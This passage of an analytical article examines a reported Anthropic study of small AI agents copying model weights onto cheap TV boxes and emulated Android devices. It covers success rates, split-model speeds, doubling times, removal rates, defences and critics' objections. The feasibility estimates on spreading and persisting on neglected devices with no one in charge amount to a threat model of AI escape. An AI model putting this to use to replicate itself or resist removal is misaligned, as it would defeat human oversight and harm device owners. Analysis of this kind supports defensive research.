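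| Setting up a model | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine types of hardware | Worked on eight types |
| Spreading | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight emulated Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

The first test was whether the hardware could run a fairly capable model. The boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The model was a version of Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google. At 8 bits per weight, it would take up 26 GB, which is far too much for one box but less than 2 GB per box when spread over 15. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens per second, or about 43 minutes for 1,000 tokens.

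In the second test, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B had to get Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, running on an unfamiliar machine. The nine types of hardware included a small Nvidia board, a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Some of these machines are far more powerful than a TV box, so the test is better evidence of how agents cope with varied hardware than with cheap hardware.

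When an agent failed or got stuck, the researchers' harness started a new one and gave it the previous agent's notes. This raised the success rate from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the model's weights. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference. According to 华尔街见闻, this was because the small model didn't know what to ask.

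The third test most closely resembled a worm. The researchers placed an agent on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. It reached all eight machines in every trial but one, in which it reached seven. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that could complete the whole task. Smaller ones could do individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

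GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on the emulated devices, not a copy of itself, and nothing suggests that Llama could have continued the attack alone. GLM-5.2 can't have been running on anything like a TV box, because its about 753 billion parameters would fill the memory of more than 90 boxes even at 4 bits each. It presumably ran on data-centre GPUs while the agents on the emulated devices sent it requests, much as the Toronto worm's agents did.

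*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers also let the devices accept commands over a debugging connection without a password, and that the study treats its results as an upper bound for this reason. Using cloud machines in place of real devices may matter as much for the hardware argument, because a cloud machine can imitate Android's software while having more memory than a cheap box. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4 GB at 4 bits, which would leave a real TV box with no memory for anything else.

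### Why splitting a model is slow

A model's layers have to work in order, because each needs the result of the one before. In the TV-box test, each box held two layers. The first box did its part and sent the result to the second, which did the same, and so on to the fifteenth. Only then did the model have its next token, and it needed that token before it could start on another. So for a single reply:

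> time per token = number of boxes × (time each box spends on its layers + time to send the result on)

At 0.39 tokens per second, each token took about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. At any moment, 14 of the 15 boxes were idle. Adding boxes gives the model more memory but doesn't make a single reply faster. The idle boxes can work on other replies, which raises the group's total output.

The boxes in the test were on one local network, but infected boxes would often be in different homes, and sending data between homes takes longer. If each transfer took an extra 50 milliseconds, the 15 transfers for each token would add 0.75 seconds, and the speed would fall to about 0.3 tokens per second. The model could still run at that speed.

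Larger models fare much worse. The table assumes 3 GB of each box's memory is free for weights and each box takes 0.17 seconds, as in the test. Every box in a group must also be online, because each holds layers the others lack. The last column shows how often all the boxes would be online if each were independently online 99% of the time and the group had no spares.

| Model | Boxes | Time to write 1,000 tokens | Share of the time that the whole group is online |
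|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters (as tested) | 15 | 43 minutes | 86% |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | About 125 | About 6 hours | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | About 520 | About 25 hours | 0.5% |

These figures are rough, and spare boxes would help with the last column. But the figures suggest that cheap devices can't realistically run anything close to a frontier model. Nolan reports that some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, and a model that size would need over 800 boxes even at 4 bits.

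The alternative is a model that fits on one device. Saxton, a blogger, tried this on a 4 GB single-board computer that also controls the lights at home. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 took up 768 MB at 4 bits and wrote about 13 tokens per second, over 30 times faster than the group of TV boxes. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one failure, it issued a command for a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. The four-billion-parameter version would have needed about 3.6 GB, but the board had only 3 GB to spare.

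At least for replication, the test seems to contradict Saxton's conclusion that computing power is "no longer the hard part". The model that fitted was quick but unreliable, and Saxton thinks the one that didn't fit would probably have done better. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which handled the set-up test, would need about 4.5 GB of memory at 4 bits, slightly more than a TV box has. So hardware still limits how capable a model on one cheap device can be. Splitting a model across devices allows a more capable one to run, but more slowly.

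### What slowness costs a replicator

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to have a "doubling time of days". Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security company's summary, gives Anthropic's estimates of how long it would take to set up devices to run a model: 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second, 71 to 150 hours is enough time to write roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which is plausible for an agent that has to read error messages and try again. In the Palisade experiment, where the model ran on data-centre chips, each new copy took less than an hour.

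Exponential growth makes up for some of this. A single group of 15 boxes would need 17 doublings to become 133,000 groups, or about two million boxes. That would take 51 days if the number of groups doubled every three days, or 102 days if it doubled every six, assuming that nobody removes any copies and vulnerable devices never run out.

In practice, people would remove some copies, and removal is more effective when copying is slow. The population shrinks unless each copy makes at least one more, on average, before it disappears. If making a new copy takes six days and copies last a month on average, each one makes about five. If device owners and internet providers cut the average life to five days, most copies disappear before they finish making another. The same clean-up would barely slow a replicator that needed an hour per copy. But few people ever check whether their TV box is infected,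 so copies might last a long time.

华尔街见闻 lists some defences from the study. A network operator could notice a TV box passing on a model, since even a compressed one takes up several gigabytes. Better default security also reduces the number of devices available, and British law already bans weak default passwords. Red Code adds that a device computing at full load for days is itself suspicious.

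The 26-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Security experts' objection in Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes would attract attention is therefore much weaker here.

Slowness also limits what the copies could do once they had spread. One group would write about 34,000 tokens a day, perhaps enough for a few dozen steps of an agent's work. It couldn't respond quickly to a defender, and it would struggle to sell its work. But it wouldn't need to earn rent, because the devices' owners would be paying for the electricity. The economic version of the hardware argument therefore barely applies to a replicator whose only goal is to persist.

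Kimwolf, an existing botnet (a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control), infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. The study estimates that these devices, in groups of fifteen, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) gives their combined speed as 80,000 tokens per second, equal to about 40 H100 GPUs. At 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be only about 52,000, so the higher figure may assume that each group works on more than one reply at a time.

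A small company could rent forty H100s for about $110 an hour at the October index price. A replicator would have to hijack two million devices to match them. Its advantage would be that it is hard to remove, because there would be no account to close and no single machine to switch off.

### The end-of-2026 forecast

Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small open-weight models (30 billion parameters or fewer) had improved in the past. They wrote that if that trend continues, small models will match GLM-5.2's ability in the simplified tests by the end of 2026. They add that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

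Red Code forecasts that small models could reach the level needed for reliable self-replication on commercial devices by the end of the year. The study makes a narrower claim, because GLM-5.2 reached that level with a password check removed and almost certainly ran on fast hardware. Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2 on a data-centre chip, on commercial devices it would have to do the same work at a fraction of a token per second, and those devices might disconnect at any time.

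The trend is plausible. Epoch AI's 2025 comparison put models that fit on a gaming card 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and GLM-5.2 was already behind the frontier when Anthropic tested it. The Palisade experiment provides more direct evidence. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, sometimes completed the whole sequence, though on powerful machines that were easy to break into. To spread across cheap devices, a model of this size would still have to complete the sequence reliably and on much weaker hardware.

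No published result seems to have settled the question by early December. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score before the year ends or some months later, but the timing wouldn't mean much. A better test would be whether a model running only on cheap devices, with ordinary password protection in place, can make a copy of itself that then makes another.

### Is it just another botnet?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, made the sharpest public criticism. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines were open to anyone. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still hadn't shown what Anthropic claimed in its headline.

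Kurtzer is right that nobody has demonstrated the complete replicator. Saxton quotes the study's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026), a news report first published on Ars Technica, calls the finding "necessarily tempered" because the experiment ran into significant difficulties.

His other objections are less damaging. An agent that spreads only when told to is still dangerous if somebody tells it to, and anybody can download these models. Leaving out the password made the test easier, but Kimwolf's size suggests that ordinary malware gets into such devices fairly easily. Breaking in is probably easier on badly made TV boxes than on a company's servers.

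Kimwolf also supports the view in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) that the threat is "less novel than it seems". Criminals have been taking over cheap devices by the million for years, and some of their botnets have no central server either. Most uses of these botnets, such as flooding websites with traffic, require no intelligence on the device, so an attacker who just wants a botnet has little reason to add a slow language model to it.

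According to Zhou and Freeman, a replicator could work out unfamiliar devices on its own, while ordinary malware can use only the methods programmed into it. That could matter a good deal because the devices in people's homes vary so much. Police can sometimes end a botnet by arresting the people who run it, but that wouldn't work on a replicator that made its decisions on the infected devices, with nobody in charge.

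It is less clear how large such a network could grow. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the fear of a botnet taking over the internet a month before the study, and that experts thought this might not be feasible. Anthropic's experiments don't support a fear on that scale, but they suggest that a small, slow model could persist on neglected devices and be very hard to remove completely.
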